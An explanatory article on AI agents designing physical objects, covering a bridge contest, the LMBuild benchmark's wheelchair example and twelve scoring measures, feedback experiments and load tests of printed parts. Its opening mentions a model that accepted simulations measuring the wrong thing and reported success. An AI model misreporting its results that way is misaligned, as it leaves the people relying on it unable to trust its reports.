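A solver helps only if the agent sets up the right problem. In a test by Starostina and colleagues, the weakest of six models accepted simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. The script above has a similar flaw because it treats the bridge as flat. It would give the same 151 lb for a truss with no cross-bracing, even though the top chord of that truss could bow sideways under a small fraction of that load. It also leaves out loose joints and weak bonds between printed layers.

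Those omissions would make a solver useful to the organiser as well. The organiser could run every design through the same analysis before printing, then compare each bridge's predicted load with the measured one. If the analysis predicted 100 lb for GPT-6 Astra's bridge, which held 17.5 lb, the cause of the shortfall would probably be the joints, the printing or something else the analysis left out. A prediction near 20 lb would point to the design itself. Anyone with the design files could still run this analysis on the September bridges, including Kimi K3's, which never reached the load test.

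## Objects with parts and joints: the LMBuild test

Bridge games and solvers can show whether a frame would hold, but not whether someone can put it together, and Kimi K3's bridge failed before it was assembled. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, includes assembly. Agents have to build 200 objects, from Lego models and furniture to laboratory instruments, and specify the joints, materials and order of assembly. The 30 systems tested included GPT-6 Astra, which entered the bridge contest, and Claude Opus 5, the winner's predecessor.

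### Building a wheelchair

One of the paper's examples is a wheelchair by GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a short request and a picture but no dimensions, although the instructions ask for a life-size object.

The agent first looks through a catalogue of ready-made parts. The catalogue holds at least three times as many parts as the object needs, so the agent has to pick out the right ones. If something is missing, it can make a new part by combining simple solids such as boxes and cylinders. It then places each part by its coordinates in metres, or lines up a face of one part with a face of another. These two commands, slightly simplified, would stand a wheel 60 cm across on the ground and let it turn:

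```
place_part(part_id="wheel", instance_id="left_wheel",
           position=[0.28, 0, 0.30], rotation=[0, 90, 0])
add_joint(joint_id="left_axle", type="continuous",
          parent="frame", child="left_wheel",
          axis=[1, 0, 0], origin=[0.265, 0, 0.30])
```

The wheel's centre is 30 cm above the ground, and its axle runs from side to side. With `axis=[0, 0, 1]`, the wheel would turn about a vertical line and the chair couldn't roll forward. The joint must also lie within 2 cm of both the wheel and the frame, or it doesn't count as connecting them.

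After adding the joints, the agent chooses a material for each part from a list of 23 and puts the parts in order of assembly. It can make up to 160 tool calls, but only six can check the design for faults and only four can produce pictures of it.

The option to make new parts helps strong models more than weak ones. On a sample of 25 objects, the leading models did about as well or better without a parts catalogue, while Qwen3-VL-32B's average score for soundness and design fell from 61.7 to 34.1. A model that designs a bridge from scratch also works without a catalogue.

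### What the scores measure

LMBuild has twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 100, in four groups.

**Soundness** covers whether the parts connect, whether they overlap and whether the object tips over. An object starts to tip when its tilt reaches

θ = arctan(d/h),

where h is the height of its centre of gravity and d is the horizontal distance from there to the nearest edge of its base. A wheelchair with its centre of gravity 50 cm up and 25 cm from the edge would tip at about 27°. The stability score compares this angle, and the sideways push needed at the top, with those of a real example. It doesn't involve strength, so a bridge with hopelessly thin bars could get full marks if its feet were far enough apart.

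The overlap measure is also lenient for a printed bridge. It counts two parts as colliding only if they share more than 1 cm³ and more than a set fraction of the smaller part. A 5 mm pin through a 6 mm bar takes up only 0.12 cm³ of the bar, so a designer could leave out the hole without losing marks on this measure.

**Function** covers the object's shape, its required parts and its moving joints. A joint's score is the product of six factors, including its type, axis and range of motion. A joint that scores 90% on each factor gets 0.9⁶, or 53%, so strict marking accounts for some of the low scores.

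**Design quality** covers how the object is divided into parts, how it looks and how well it matches the picture. Two AI models judge all three, and geometric checks also assess the parts and the match. Liu and colleagues adjusted the scores to fit ratings by four volunteers. On a separate set of objects, the scores put six systems in much the same order as the volunteers' ratings did, but agreement on individual designs was only moderate.

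**Physical realization** covers assembly order, materials and operability. A program tests the assembly order by sliding each part into place and checking that nothing blocks it and that the unfinished object stands up. Half the score is the share of parts placed before the first failure, so an agent that lists a seat before the frame that supports it can lose nearly half the marks for that one mistake.

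To score operability, a simulation tests the object's intended functions. It pushes a wheeled object for 1.5 seconds with a force equal to 10% of the object's weight. The object gets full marks for rolling if it tilts less than 15° and travels at least 27.6 cm, a quarter of the distance it would cover with weightless, frictionless wheels. Each function gets the score of its lowest-scoring requirement, so an object without a brake lever would get no marks for braking, however good its brakes were.

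### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

| Group | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Connected parts | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| Soundness | No overlaps | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Soundness | Stability | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Function | Shape | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Function | Required parts | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Function | Joints and motion | 41.7 | 42.7 |
| Design quality | Division into parts | 76.0 | 76.4 |
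| Design quality | Looks | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| Design quality | Match with the picture | 74.9 | 68.2 |
| Physical realization | Assembly order | 60.9 | 58.7 |
| Physical realization | Materials | 80.4 | 84.4 |
| Physical realization | Operability in simulation | 19.2 | 22.1 |

GPT-6 Astra led on seven measures and averaged 66.5, while Claude Opus 5 led on five and averaged 65.4. The highest operability score of any system was Claude Opus 5's 22.1, so these objects rarely worked fully.

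The choice of objects could easily change the ranking. Liu and colleagues compared the results on two separate samples of 50 objects. Claude Opus 5 was 2.0 points ahead on physical realization in one sample, and GPT-6 Astra was 1.1 points ahead in the other. The leader in soundness also differed between the samples.

GPT-6 Astra made more errors in joining parts than Claude Opus 5, a difference that the averages don't show and that could matter in a bridge. It left an assembly disconnected on 21.0% of the objects, compared with 6.5% for Claude Opus 5, and had overlapping parts on 13.0%, compared with 4.0%. Most of these faults were small and would be easy to fix, but a gap at one important joint can remove most of a truss's strength. This is at best weak evidence about the September contest, because someone assembling GPT-6 Astra's bridge would probably have noticed a loose bar.

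### Why the bridge results were so much further apart

In Nickson's contest, Claude Opus 5.5's bridge held more than seven times as much as GPT-6 Astra's. The near-tie in LMBuild doesn't contradict this, mainly because LMBuild doesn't measure load. Two bridges that differed only in the thickness of their top chords would get practically the same stability score, even if one held seven times as much as the other. In Zhao and colleagues' game levels, vehicles at least had to cross the bridge. LMBuild's scores are also capped at 100, while the load a bridge can hold has no set maximum.

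The number of objects in a contest also matters, because a single object can produce a clear winner even when two models are close on average. At least one function worked on 70.0% of Claude Opus 5's objects and 64.5% of GPT-6 Astra's. If the two models' results were independent, a contest with one randomly chosen object would have a clear winner about 44% of the time: only Claude Opus 5 would build a working function in 25% of contests, and only GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The true figure is probably lower, because an object that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Each model built each object only once, so the results don't show how much its attempts at the same object vary.

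Claude Opus 5.5 may simply be a better designer than Claude Opus 5. Versions of a model can differ a lot. Claude Fable's score on BenchCAD 2.1, for example, nearly doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Liu and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, so their results can't show how much of the gap came from the new version.

The tasks also require different skills. Required motions in LMBuild failed most often because the model had not made the moving part, such as a lid or a handle. A bridge has no such parts, so a model that often omits them could still design a good truss.

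The harnesses in Nickson's contest are unknown, so differences between them could also have widened the gap. In LMBuild, the two models had the same instructions, building tools and limits, but Claude ran in Anthropic's command-line program and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex.

### Second attempts and the wording of the request

Liu and colleagues also let the agents revise their objects over three rounds. After each round, an agent received pictures and a list of faults, such as overlaps, loose parts and missing materials. Scores rose by only about 2% overall. The agents could already inspect their work during the first round, so the extra rounds mostly gave them more attempts.

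Claude Opus 5 built a toaster with a recognisable bread slot but no lever, timer or ejection mechanism. Spelling out an object's functional requirements in the request helped much more, raising scores for required parts by 10.3 points and for operability by 12.0 points, averaged across the models.

Part of that gain comes from telling the models what the benchmark will check, because the researchers took the added requirements from the same list of facts they used for scoring. The result is still relevant to a bridge contest, because a prompt could state the requirements that decide the outcome, such as that the bridge must stand on its own, go together by hand and not bow sideways. If the prompt leaves them out, the contest partly tests how well each model guesses them. Stating requirements may also be safer than giving examples, since an example of a strong bridge lowered GPT-5's success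 rate in BuildArena.

A stated load could limit a design. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes agents that aim to design parts that can withstand two to five times a given load, a ratio called the safety factor. When the agents received feedback from stress calculations, their designs moved into that range and the volume of the parts fell.

Feedback may still help agents, even though revision brought only a small gain in LMBuild. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the help that agents received across 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches and clocks. The table shows how many mechanisms passed a separate final test in simulation.

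| Help during design | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Set tests, pass or fail only | 0 | 8 |
| Set tests with detailed results | 22 | 19 |

The zero includes runs that GPT-6 Astra ended before testing was complete, so it exaggerates the harm of pass-or-fail feedback. The gain from detailed results is still large. In one case, a gripper designed by Claude Fable 5.1 picked up a block but tipped it over on release. The test recorded no force on the second grip, which needed at least 10 newtons. Claude widened the gripping pads and the block's support, and the second grip reached 14.4 newtons.

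LMBuild's fault list didn't include measurements of whether the object worked, which may be why revision helped so little there. For a bridge, feedback like the gripper's would be the load at which the bridge failed and which bar failed first.

### Tests of printed parts

Liu and colleagues caution that a good LMBuild score doesn't show that an object is safe or ready to make. Their simulations leave out manufacturing tolerances, the strength of fasteners, fracture and sustained loads. They call for further tests in which people or robots make, assemble and operate the designs.

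No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a controlled load test of printed parts designed by a language model. Zhang and colleagues printed several of their mechanisms, including a counter and a timer, and filmed them working, but presented these only as examples.

Some experiments did test printed parts, but they used the language model for a different task. *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) cites compression tests by Jadhav and colleagues, in which parts held more load when a language model monitored the print and adjusted the settings. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that recommends a material and print orientation for an existing shape. After the system revised its advice, the share of prints suitable for their task rose from 66.7% to 91.7%.

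*Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) reports a test much like a bridge contest. The researchers printed beams in carbon-filled nylon, rested them on two rollers and loaded them in the middle. An optimisation program shaped the beams with help from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a large arch". CLIP doesn't write designs, so the test isn't evidence of how well a language model would design a beam.

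In the closest physical test of a language model's own designs, Pak and colleagues used an agent in Claude Code to design four rockets between 800 and 1,150 mm long. The agent could simulate flights, write scripts for the parts and estimate their weight with a slicer. The researchers guided it throughout, designed some of the smaller parts themselves and handled the printing. Some of the large printed parts cracked, and the team filled the gaps with epoxy.

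All four rockets flew stably on 3 May 2026, and two came back fit to fly again. Altimeters on two of the four recorded peak heights of 276 m and 479 m, which were 16 to 19% below the agent's predictions.

The rocket that reached 276 m broke apart in the air. The charge that releases the parachute fired about four seconds late, so the parachute opened at a higher speed and pulled harder on the printed body. The body split, and the bolt that anchored the parachute came out of its printed mount. Nobody measured the force when this happened, so the flight gives no figure for the design's strength.
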